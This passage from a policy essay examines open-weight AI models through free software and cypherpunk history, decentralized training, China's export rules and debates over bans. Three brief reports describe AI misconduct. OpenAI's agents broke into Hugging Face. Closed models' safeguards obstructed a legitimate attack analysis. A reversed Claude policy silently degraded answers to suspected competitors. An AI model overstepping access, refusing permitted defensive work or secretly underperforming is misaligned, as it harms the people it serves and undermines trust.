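| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Over the internet, approved participants | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | Over the internet, approved participants | 24.2 |
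| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Over the internet, open to all | 67.1 |
| K2 Diamond | 65 billion | Data centre | 65.5 |
| Llama 2, small version | 7 billion | Data centre | 41.7 |
| Llama 2, large version | 70 billion | Data centre | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B does as well as the large Llama 2 on this exam after training on about half as much text, though it does somewhat worse on most of the other tests. It is the best evidence so far that people can pretrain a sizeable model over the internet. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, nearly three years earlier. And although anyone could join the training, each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, a server that costs several hundred thousand dollars.

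Pluralis Research used smaller machines to train Pluralis-8B, which *Agora* (2026) describes. For 40 days, 330 contributors used mostly consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only some of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to the next, so none needed enough memory for the whole model. Splitting a model this way gets easier as models grow, because the amount of data to pass on rises in proportion to a layer's width, while the amount of calculation rises with its square. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a data centre with H100 chips, and the model was nearly as good as one the company trained centrally for comparison. In its choice of hardware, this is the closest anyone has come to Raymond's bazaar, but the model has only 8.6 billion weights.

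The researchers at Pluralis want contributors to own such models collectively and earn money from them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without ever assembling its full weights in one place. Since nobody could take a copy, the group could charge for use and pay its members. This aim conflicts with the liberty argument because the same design would prevent anyone from forking the model or running it on a laptop in a country that had blocked the network. Gladstein's dissident would still depend on gatekeepers, but on several hundred instead of one.

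Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts problems and developers strengthen what worked, is easier to spread out because many machines can produce attempts while a few adjust the weights. Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines this way for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), but started from QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. It then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally. In its own press release, the crypto company 0G Labs (2026) claims a larger decentralized model than any of these, with 107 billion weights, trained in 2025 with technology developed jointly with China Mobile. The company promises to release the weights after a second training run.

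### How far it could grow

All these models took far less computation to train than frontier models. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵, some forty times as much, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest finished decentralized runs used a thousand times less computation than models such as Grok 4.

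Since 2020, decentralized training runs had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, they would catch up with the frontier in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last. Epoch's best precedent for volunteer computing is Folding@home, whose members lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the project could carry out 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, which would match the number used to train the largest Chinese models of October 2026 if every machine could work on training at full speed. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, a large enough investment for a frontier model. Epoch concludes that decentralized networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

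Folding@home's members donated their spare computing power, while Bitcoin's miners expect a profit. If the comparison is any guide, volunteers might one day train a respectable model that is some years behind the best, but a community training frontier models would consist mostly of investors.

### Waiting for the next release

In the meantime, a community depends on whoever gives it a model to start from. For several years that was mainly Meta. Tan and colleagues counted about 6 million downloads of an 8-billion-weight Llama model in January 2026, compared with 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 170,000 for a model in the Allen Institute's OLMo family.

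In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark. Meta had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express's *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Anyone with a copy of Llama could keep using it but couldn't produce the next version. In August Meta partly reversed itself and released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that fits in under 20 GB of memory, under a licence that allows any use. Meta's engineers had trained it on the outputs of a much larger model.

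When Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg promised to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Mint reports in *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* that he wrote that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence and that open models spread power more widely. This is the liberty argument, and he may well believe it. But he had closed Meta's new models and reopened one within four months, and the people who built on Llama had no say in either decision.

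Many of them had already moved to Chinese models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 percent, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Developers had made more than 151,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese weights. American companies may yet release more open models. Poolside, a model maker valued at $12 billion, said it had refocused entirely on open models and called this the only ideological decision it had ever made (Dotan 2026, *Soaring Costs Prompt Fresh Interest in Open Source AI*).

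On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. Exporters would need a licence for a model's weights and core technology if the model has at least 2 trillion weights, took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten by performance, usage or some other measure. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which is above the first threshold, and Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The draft would ban exports of some systems, including those with powerful abilities to attack computers.

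The proposal doesn't cover weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Exporters had to begin registering covered transfers at once, and the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at free downloads. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that officials promised simple procedures for open-source releases, such as automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether those licences will be mere paperwork or a new means of control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing has made clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so.

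DeepSeek's tests for its own releases create a similar uncertainty within one company. Free software had nothing quite like this. If every company that funded Linux development had withdrawn in the same year, work would have slowed badly, but anyone who stayed would have had the same source code and enough computing power to continue. By contrast, someone with the weights of Kimi K3 has a very good model that will slowly go out of date.

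### Public money, copyleft and scheduled releases

Tan and colleagues propose that governments, universities and non-profits pay for shared computers on which people can train, adapt and run open models. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) defined public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and presented it as an alternative to open source. Tan and colleagues now think that open source needs public AI, because a model is of little use to people who can't afford to run it.

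Open AI projects have already trained models on public computers. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 projects, found that the French government gave supercomputer time to BigScience, the international collaboration that trained the language model BLOOM, and that a Swiss national centre did much the same for the Apertus model. LAION, a non-profit group that has trained models on German and Italian public machines, makes an audio model with about 14 million downloads a month, more than the Llama model in the same count. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes how to pretrain a model with about a trillion weights on shared European public computers.

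Enough computing power is harder to get. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million chip-hours, about a third of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. Tan and colleagues support the project but call the quality of its models so far unremarkable compared with Qwen or DeepSeek.

The main objection to public AI is that governments run technology projects slowly and wastefully, and that interest groups capture them. Tan and colleagues reply that public institutions also produced GPS and the internet, and that several countries could share control, as they do at the physics laboratory CERN. Capture is the more serious worry for the liberty argument, because citizens would be relying on the state to protect them from the state itself. Publishing the weights partly addresses this worry, but a government could still decline to pay for the next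 model.

In *Histomat of F/OSS*, Hong Minhee proposes extending copyleft to training. Hong is happy for companies to train on free code but objects when the resulting models become their exclusive property, and wants to rewrite free software licences to prevent this. Of all the proposals, this one descends most directly from free software, because it would also use copyleft to stop companies from making shared work proprietary. The new licences would have to follow the Affero GPL rather than the ordinary GPL, since a company that keeps a model on its own servers never distributes a copy.

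A copyleft condition binds only people who need the copyright holder's permission. In June 2025 two federal judges in California, in separate lawsuits against Anthropic and Meta, ruled that training on books was fair use, which requires no permission, though one of them said that authors with better evidence might win. If higher courts agree, a company could ignore a clause requiring it to share models trained on the licensed code. Such a clause might have some force in Europe, where the law gives rights holders more scope to refuse, but a company might then leave the code out of its training data. The clause also wouldn't give a community the money to train its own model.

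The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes a bargain with the companies that have the money to build models. American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Under the institute's plan, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe. Developers could then plan around future releases, which they couldn't do with Llama.

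The institute concedes that its target is narrow. A model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its maker's trade secrets. A laboratory that disliked those terms could forgo the protection and release nothing. The release schedule would also depend on evaluators' approval, so communities would have a more reliable donor but would still depend on donors. The plan might suit Gladstein's argument, which requires only access to the weights, whoever supplies them, but it does less for anyone who hoped that citizens would build models as they had built Linux.

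Free software assumes that a community can carry on without the original maker. That assumption holds poorly for large models, well for the programs that run them, and partly for small models, which volunteers have begun to train together. If a company withdraws, users keep everything it has already published but have no assured way to replace the company.

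## Whose freedom: users, companies and nations

People who depend on companies for their models also depend on the companies' reasons for publishing them. Stallman wanted to give users control of their own computing, but by July 2026 the most prominent defence of open weights was a letter from technology companies about competition and American leadership. This change of purpose began in 1998, when some supporters of free software decided to promote it to businesses as "open source".

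### The split of 1998

In January 1998 Netscape, whose web browser was losing ground to Microsoft's, announced that it would publish the browser's source code. Eric Raymond came to California to advise the company, and he and a few others met to plan how to win over more firms. According to the Open Source Initiative's history (2006), they met on 3 February and thought that the "pragmatic, business-case grounds" behind Netscape's decision could persuade other people too. They chose the label "open source" to set their approach apart from "free software", which had philosophical and political associations.

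Christine Peterson, who ran the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology and AI think tank, had thought of the term. Her article *How I coined the term 'open source'* dates the meeting to 5 February and gives a different reason for the change. She says that newcomers thought "free" referred to price, so every conversation had to begin with an explanation, and that nobody raised political objections to the old name. Raymond endorsed her account in a comment below the article. He added that he had privately thought of the meeting as planning a marketing campaign, and had liked the new term because it was "ideologically neutral". Both accounts can be true, since Peterson and Raymond had different reasons for wanting a new term.

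In *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software*, Stallman accepts that "open source" and "free software" cover nearly the same programs, but objects that the newer term leaves out users' right to control their software. Supporters of open source recommend sharing code because it produces better software. The free software movement holds that users are entitled to control their programs even when a proprietary one works better. Stallman imagines showing an excellent proprietary program to a member of each camp. The open source enthusiast asks for a copy, while the free software activist turns it down and supports a free replacement.

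Stallman also expected that people who had come to free software for practical reasons would leave once a company offered them something more convenient. The Open Source Initiative replies in *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* that open source was "consciously a marketing programme" for free software and spread software freedom as a result. Stallman concedes that open source brought in many users but says it didn't teach them to defend their freedom.

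His worry applies more strongly to AI than to operating systems. Linux eventually became better than its proprietary rivals for many jobs, so people had little reason to go back. The best closed models have usually been ahead of the best open-weight ones. Someone who chose an open-weight model only for its price and quality has no reason to keep it when a closed model becomes cheaper or better.

### Three statements of purpose

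The Free Software Definition, Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, and the industry letter of July 2026 all defend the freedom to study and modify technology, but they differ over whom it is for.

| Text | Who gains control | Whose power it limits | A characteristic phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Software Definition | Whoever runs the program | The program's developer | "instrument of unjust power" |
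| Zuckerberg, 2024 | Developers, and Meta itself | Closed model makers, and Apple | "control our own destiny" |
| Industry letter, 2026 | Organisations, and the United States | A few providers of closed models | "institutional sovereignty" |

Stallman's movement always wanted to free businesses as well as other users. The Free Software Foundation's definition grants the right to run a program to "any kind of person or organization", and treats a licence that forbids commercial use as nonfree. But it gives companies no special place, and it mentions nations mainly as obstacles. A free licence may not make obeying a country's nontrivial export controls a condition of use, because that would extend the restrictions to people outside the country.

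Zuckerberg expected open AI models to overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that large technology companies built. Linux won because developers could change it and it cost less. In his letter, he argues that open models are good for developers, for Meta and for the world. Developers can adapt a model, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta, which had long resented Apple's rules about what it could offer on iPhones, would be "freed up to build much better services". It also lost little by giving Llama away, because it didn't sell access to models. Zuckerberg turns to ordinary people in the last part, where he argues that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

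The Linux precedent supports his argument better for developers than for everyone else. He notes that most phones now run on Linux and that everyone benefits from the superior products. But Stallman points out that many Android phones and other devices won't run a version of Linux that their owner has changed, a practice he calls "tivoization" after the TiVo video recorder. The manufacturer uses the freedom Linux gives it to build a good phone, but the buyer has no control over the Linux inside.

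The third text, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), opens with the "early open-source software pioneers" who, in the 1980s, rejected the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Its signatories credit this movement, which let developers "study, modify, and improve software", with creating a shared foundation on which American engineers and entrepreneurs built their "institutional sovereignty". They write that the United States now faces a similar choice with AI.

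The signatories' claim of descent is documented but inaccurate. The 1980s movement that fits their description is Stallman's, and nobody in it used the label "open source", which Peterson's colleagues adopted in 1998. Stallman objected mainly to the developer's power over users, not to secrecy holding software back. The signatories credit the free software movement with the reasons that open source supporters substituted for its own.

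The letter keeps much of the practical content of free software. It defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run", which covers the freedoms to run and change a program, but it doesn't mention the freedom to pass on copies. The signatories also want customers to control their own data and avoid being locked into one provider, and Stallman would agree with both aims.

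The letter describes benefits for startups, established businesses, universities, public institutions and "Americans", mostly lower costs, competition and national strength. It does not contain the words freedom, liberty, privacy or citizen. Stallman would refuse a better closed program, but the signatories advise organisations to reserve "frontier-scale capability" for the hardest problems and use cheaper models for the rest.

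The omission is only weak evidence of what the signatories believe. They were trying to persuade a US administration that cares about American leadership, and Mistral, a French company, signed too. Raymond had made the same kind of choice when he looked for a term that executives would accept. But the omission limits which rules the letter can be used to oppose. If open weights matter because American organisations need them, a government could respond by allowing approved organisations to use powerful models and forbidding private people to download them. Gladstein's argument about the dissident would rule out that policy. The letter's account of whom open weights are for would not, although the policy would be a poor answer on competition because it would shut out new firms.

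### Who signed, and why Anthropic did not

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the letter to the release of Kimi K3 and the Trump administration's talk of acting against Chinese models. The signatories defend open models in general and never mention China.

Nvidia assembled the letter, and 25 organisations signed the first version, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign it. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as sharing a critical position on open models. Masnick (2026) writes in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, on the technology policy site Techdirt, that the absence of the three leading laboratories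 quickly became the main news, which led Google and OpenAI to sign within days.

By 28 July the letter had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Microsoft's later copy lists about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX and EleutherAI. Neither the Free Software Foundation nor the Open Source Initiative is among them, though this doesn't show that either refused. Signing required little of a company, because the letter's requests are directed at policymakers and it commits no signatory to publishing weights. OpenAI's quick change of mind is therefore better evidence of how it wanted to appear than of its plans.

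Dario Amodei explained why he did not sign in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the misusers he fears. He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

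He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite at least as likely, and wanted each model tested before release to settle the question. The signatories are more cautious about safeguards than his summary implies, writing only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, but they state flatly that open models broaden defence.

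Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed that governments keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Masnick accepts that the company opposes a ban on open models but says it wants to ban distillation, which he says is what makes them good. He also finds the complaint hypocritical from a company that built a library of pirated books. Amodei's case against a ban deserves some weight because, as he notes, a ban would have protected Anthropic from competitors. That reasoning doesn't extend to the testing and limits on distillation he supports, since both could burden rivals. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, considers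 Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. Amodei did welcome proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The limits on distillation would also not affect some open models, such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta trained on the outputs of its own larger model.

Political repression is central to Amodei's post, though the letter never mentions it. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them against its own people, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. Gladstein would protect the dissident by giving her a model, while Amodei would prevent her government from building a better one. A country could try to do both, but Amodei's measures give her nothing to use herself, and a model on her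 laptop does little to stop a state with cameras and paid informers.

### Those who still argue from individual liberty

Some defenders of open models do appeal to individual freedom. In a November 2026 post, the Cato Institute warned of the consequences "for innovation and liberty" if government favours one kind of model over another. It also said open models can help prevent a top-down approach in which government interferes with people's access to information or services. This liberty argument takes up a small part of the post. Most of the rest concerns flexibility, cost and choice, and the last sentence warns of harm to the American industry's global competitiveness.

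David Friedberg, an investor and a host of the All-In podcast, was more emphatic. Two days before the podcast's 20 November episode, Reuters had reported that officials were discussing a rule to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Freedom Bunker (2026), a website that reposts political articles, quotes Friedberg as calling such measures "the path of tyranny". He argued that any group with the power to decide what people may see and use becomes tyrannical, even unintentionally, because it believes it is right. He also said that restrictions would create a protected monopoly for closed products, and that if its owners worked with government agencies, they would together gain power "over you, the individual".

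His general argument resembles the hackers' distrust of authority and Jeffries's point that a trustworthy institution may not stay trustworthy. But it fits the proposal poorly, because a company that has to name its model can go on using it, and a private person with a model on a laptop would have had nothing to disclose. The stronger objection is that officials wanted the rule to discourage companies from using Chinese models, so disclosure might have worked as a mild ban. Friedberg also cited Android as open source that gave most of the world's phones unfettered access to the internet. Android did make phones cheap and plentiful, but Stallman uses it as an example of free code in devices that their owners can't change.

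In *Gaslighting Openness*, Armin Ronacher (2026), a longtime open source developer, also starts from the individual but reaches a different view of government. He complains that Apple decides who may reach the data on a phone that belongs to someone else, and that Anthropic presents restrictions on its models as safety when it has a financial interest in them. He allows that some of the restrictions may be defensible. But he wants the European Union to enforce its Digital Markets Act, which forces large platforms to open up, even though he usually dislikes European regulation. Some supporters of free software share Friedberg's view that the state helps companies control people, while others think, like Ronacher, that it can make companies give up control.

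### Does openness mainly serve large firms?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published the best-known criticism of corporate openness in Nature in November 2024. Whittaker heads Signal, the encrypted messaging service, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In an earlier version, published in 2023, they complained that people were projecting the "original promises of the open source movement" onto AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

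"Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters" (2024) examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build an AI system. An open release can let outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. It doesn't give them the data, labour or chips, so the companies that control these resources remain as powerful as before. Openness can even strengthen those companies. When developers learn a framework that Meta or Google created, they build systems compatible with the company's own, and the company can adopt the best of their work.

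The list of signatories to the 2026 letter is consistent with this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out servers. All of them can earn money when a hospital switches from a closed model to an open one. Since the largest models don't fit on home computers, many people who leave a closed provider will become another large company's customers.

The critics argue that publishing weights changes too little, but they don't oppose openness. The AI Now Institute calls "meaningful openness" a key part of AI in the public interest because it challenges entrenched power.

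The best reply is that people can benefit from a release whatever its motive. Meta's reasons for publishing Llama didn't affect anyone's ability to run it offline, and members of r/LocalLLaMA who understood those reasons were often grateful anyway. A school can likewise use the code that companies contribute to Linux. Widder and his colleagues also don't show that closed models would leave citizens better off.

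Motive does matter for the next release. People who had built on Llama learned this when Meta closed its new models.

Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, shares the critics' worry about concentration, though he co-founded the software company Databricks. He describes how Anthropic adopted a policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Researchers protested and the company reversed the policy. Konwinski objects that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". He proposes a research commons with enough computing power for independent scientists to work near the frontier, but doesn't think openness at all costs is the answer. His plan would mainly free researchers, whose discoveries would benefit other people, as would the mistakes they caught.

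### The citizen on the other side of the desk

Many people will meet AI mainly through a bank, a clinic, an employer or a government office. If the organisation runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it has the control promised in the letter. Whether that control helps the people who deal with the organisation depends on what they need protection from.

Suppose a lawyer uses a model to search a client's papers, which the firm already holds and must keep secret. If the firm runs the model itself, no outside supplier receives the papers, so the client gains privacy without using the model. Mishcon de Reya considers open models important for sensitive data and regulated work. The client's privacy still depends on how well the firm secures its own computers, and a small firm may do this worse than a large supplier. The client may also gain continuity, because the firm could keep working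 through an interruption like the one that cut off Fable 5.

Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent. The open weights let Airbnb adapt the agent, switch hosting providers and save money, and competition may lead it to pass on some of the savings. But a guest disputing a refund is dealing with a model Airbnb set up for its own purposes. She can't change its instructions, and downloading Qwen herself wouldn't get her money back. The four freedoms weren't meant for her situation because they protect people who use a program, and here Airbnb is the user.

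Someone in her position can benefit when a supplier has some power over the company. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A supplier that controls its model can at least object to such uses. A government agency with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't need anyone's agreement, and the letter's "institutional sovereignty" would belong to the agency.

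A company's ability to refuse an army is a weak safeguard, because an agency can find a more willing supplier. The company can also refuse a newspaper or a protest group, and citizens have no say in either decision. The example shows that a customer's control over a model is good for the public only if the customer uses it in ways that benefit the public. It doesn't show that closed models protect liberty better than open ones.

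When the danger comes from the organisation itself, people need to know that a model took part in a decision, and they need someone with the authority to overturn it. A disclosure rule could help with the first need. If a company named its model, researchers could test the public version for known faults, though not the company's changes to it. The rule officials were discussing in November would have been poorly suited to this because it concerned only Chinese models.

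Free software's idea of the user applies well to organisations, which can now control their AI much as they control their Linux servers. It applies to individuals only when they run a model themselves, and hardly at all to people who are the subject of decisions made by someone else's model.

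## Publishing tools instead of waiting for laws

The companies behind the letter of July 2026 asked a government to leave open weights alone, but the cypherpunks of the early 1990s expected little from such requests. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an encryption chip for telephones whose keys government agencies would hold. Timothy May didn't expect the public to side with him on such questions, and he told Steven Levy, who was writing about the group for Wired, that he would lose if Americans voted on cryptography. He said Americans believed both that their own affairs were nobody else's business and that people with secrets must have something to hide. Elon University keeps the passage in an archive of early predictions about the internet. Expecting to lose a vote gave the cypherpunks a reason to look for methods that didn't need one.

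### Two manifestos

May predicted in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* that encryption would let people talk, trade and sign contracts without learning one another's names. This would make it harder for governments to tax, regulate and keep secrets, and for companies to protect intellectual property. He wrote the manifesto in mid-1988 and handed it out at a cryptography conference that year. When he posted it to the cypherpunks' mailing list in November 1992, he said he had read it at their founding meeting that September. In *Cyphernomicon*, the FAQ he compiled for the group in 1994, May said he had written the manifesto quickly, as an ironic imitation of the *Communist Manifesto*.

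In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". Someone who buys a magazine with cash has this power because the shop doesn't need to know who they are. Electronic transactions leave records, and Hughes thought that governments and companies would always gain by using them. He therefore argued, under the slogan "Cypherpunks write code", that people who wanted privacy would have to build it.

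In a shorter version posted to the mailing list, which Elon University also preserves, Hughes says the cypherpunks write code because their own privacy is at stake. In the manifesto he gives a broader reason, that nobody can have privacy "unless we all do". This explains why they gave the code away, because an encrypted message attracts attention if hardly anyone uses encryption, and the recipient can't read it without the program.

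The cypherpunks' founders disagreed about the state. May looked forward to the state losing much of its control over trade and taxes. Hughes also deplored laws on cryptography, but he wrote that privacy must be "part of a social contract" and that people should deploy these systems for the common good. John Gilmore had helped found the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought for civil liberties in the courts and in Washington. The three could still cooperate because working encryption software served all their aims.

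### How copies defeat a ban

Neither manifesto sets out the whole mechanism in order, but together they imply five steps.

1. Somebody writes a tool and releases it to everyone.
2. Copies spread at almost no cost, and each is as good as the original.
3. Nobody has a list of the copies, so no office can recall them.
4. A ban therefore has to reach every user, including those abroad, whereas laws reach "only so far as a nation's border", as Hughes put it.
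5. The law gives up on suppressing the tool and adapts to it.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the third step is. Suppose that police are so good at their work that they find and erase any given copy with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that they erase all of them is

0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of copies.

If the police have a 99 percent chance of destroying any one copy of a program, they have about a 90 percent chance of destroying every copy if there are ten, but only about one chance in 23,000 if there are a thousand. This assumes that each copy survives independently of the others. If a thousand people all rely on one website, the police need to find only that website. Hughes claimed that software can't be destroyed and that "a widely dispersed system can't be shut down". The second claim doesn't apply to a system that a few companies run.

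Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP had gone through most of these steps before the group existed. In 1991 a clause in a US Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to ensure that the government could read messages when the law allowed. Zimmermann hurried to finish his program, and a friend uploaded it to electronic bulletin boards from pay phones around the San Francisco Bay Area. The clause never became law. By then PGP had reached computers abroad, and the US government could not have removed it from them.

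The fifth step is a prediction about governments and doesn't follow from the other four. The United States loosened its export controls on encryption in 2000, but companies that wanted to sell secure products had lobbied for the change, so the spread of free copies was not the only cause.

### The LLaMA leak and Mistral's link

Meta's first LLaMA models went through the same steps against the company's wishes. In February 2023 Meta announced four models with 7 to 65 billion weights and offered them only to researchers who applied, under a licence that forbade commercial use. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them, and GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a popular download script. The weights became widely available anyway (Stanley 2025, *Open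 vs. Closed*).

Meta's notices asked companies to take down pages, and the companies did. But nobody knew who had already downloaded the files, so Meta could not send those people notices. The largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which a home connection of 100 megabits a second can download in three hours. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest one running on a laptop. Meta was only enforcing a licence, however. If a state had made possession a crime, more people would have deleted their copies out of fear, even if very few were caught.

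Meta adapted by offering Llama 2 to anyone that July. The leak probably made this easier, since the company had seen what outsiders did with the models, but Meta also had commercial reasons to undercut its rivals.

On 27 September 2023 the French company Mistral AI used the leaker's method to release its own model, which had 7 billion weights. It posted a magnet link on Twitter without any explanation. A magnet link is a line of text used with the file-sharing system BitTorrent, and it contains a fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the files. The user's program finds other computers that have files with that fingerprint, downloads pieces from several of them at once, checks that each piece is genuine, and begins sharing pieces with others. Mistral did not need its own server, and deleting the post would have done little to stop the downloads, since anyone could paste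 the link elsewhere.

BitTorrent is traceable, unlike the network May had predicted, because people who share a file can see one another's internet addresses. The file also becomes unavailable once nobody shares it. Mistral owned the model and licensed it for any use, so it wasn't defying anybody by releasing it. The release resembles cypherpunk practice, but the post cited no predecessor. Of the groups that publish weights, EleutherAI has the clearest documented link to the cypherpunks, since it described itself as "cypherpunk-esque".

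A better example of weights beyond a government's control is DeepSeek's R1, which the company published in January 2025. Users soon found that the model avoided subjects censored in China, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The American search company Perplexity fine-tuned a copy to remove the censorship, and the Chinese government could not recall it. Stanley adds that nobody knows how thorough such retraining is, especially if the developer left the forbidden material out of the training text.

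### What a ban could reach

In November 2026, *Where the Weight Lies*, by Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026), asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement it. The most common answer is that it couldn't, because people abroad would keep downloading the files and only law-abiding Americans would stop. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He thinks a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he wants the government to test capable models and outlaw those that fail.

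MacCarthy argues that a government would not need to find every copy of a forbidden model. Most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers that belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four are subject to American law. A determined person could still obtain the model, but ordinary firms would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards. He compares this with gun control. Many governments have banned guns despite the objection that only outlaws would then have them, and he thinks the bans have greatly improved public safety.

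*The Cyphernomicon* (1994) makes the same comparison but favours the gun owner, treating cryptography and guns as protection that individuals provide for themselves in advance. The comparison fits AI models poorly, whichever side uses it. Somebody has to manufacture a gun, carry it across a border and hide it. A model with 7 billion weights fits on a memory stick, and anyone can copy it in minutes, so a ban on possessing it would work worse than a ban on guns. Kimi K3 fits on a large hard drive, but running it takes machines that few households could buy, so a ban on running it would be easier to enforce than most gun laws.

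A government therefore has several targets, and its chances differ with each.

| Target | Whom the government must reach | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on private computers | Every owner, at home and abroad | Almost none |
| Download sites | Hugging Face and a few others | Fewer casual downloads, while private sharing continues |
| Hosting of the largest models | Cloud companies and model hosts | Most people in the country lose access |
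| Use by businesses | Firms with lawyers and auditors | Most comply |
| Chips | A few manufacturers and their customers | Slower training of new models |
| The next release | The model's maker | No release, if the maker is within reach |

Hosted closed models have no equivalent of the first row. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) begins with the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 worldwide. Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

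Business use is one such chokepoint. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which Americans may not export certain goods without a licence. In 2025 it considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories, which SiliconANGLE says would have effectively barred American companies from using their models. The list formally restricts what Americans send to a company, so its effect on model files they have already downloaded is less clear than SiliconANGLE suggests, but a large firm's lawyers would seldom let it take the legal risk.

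The government raised the threat again in July 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes the harm such a step could do. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because the analysis required sending them real attack commands. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and did in hours what would usually have taken days. An American ban on using Chinese weights would have made Hugging Face's best tool illegal, unless the ban allowed exceptions.

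### The disclosure proposal

By November officials were considering a much milder measure, the disclosure rule that David Friedberg attacked. The Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Three people described the plan to Reuters, which could not tell whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Officials preferred disclosure to new restrictions, which might anger industry or Beijing.

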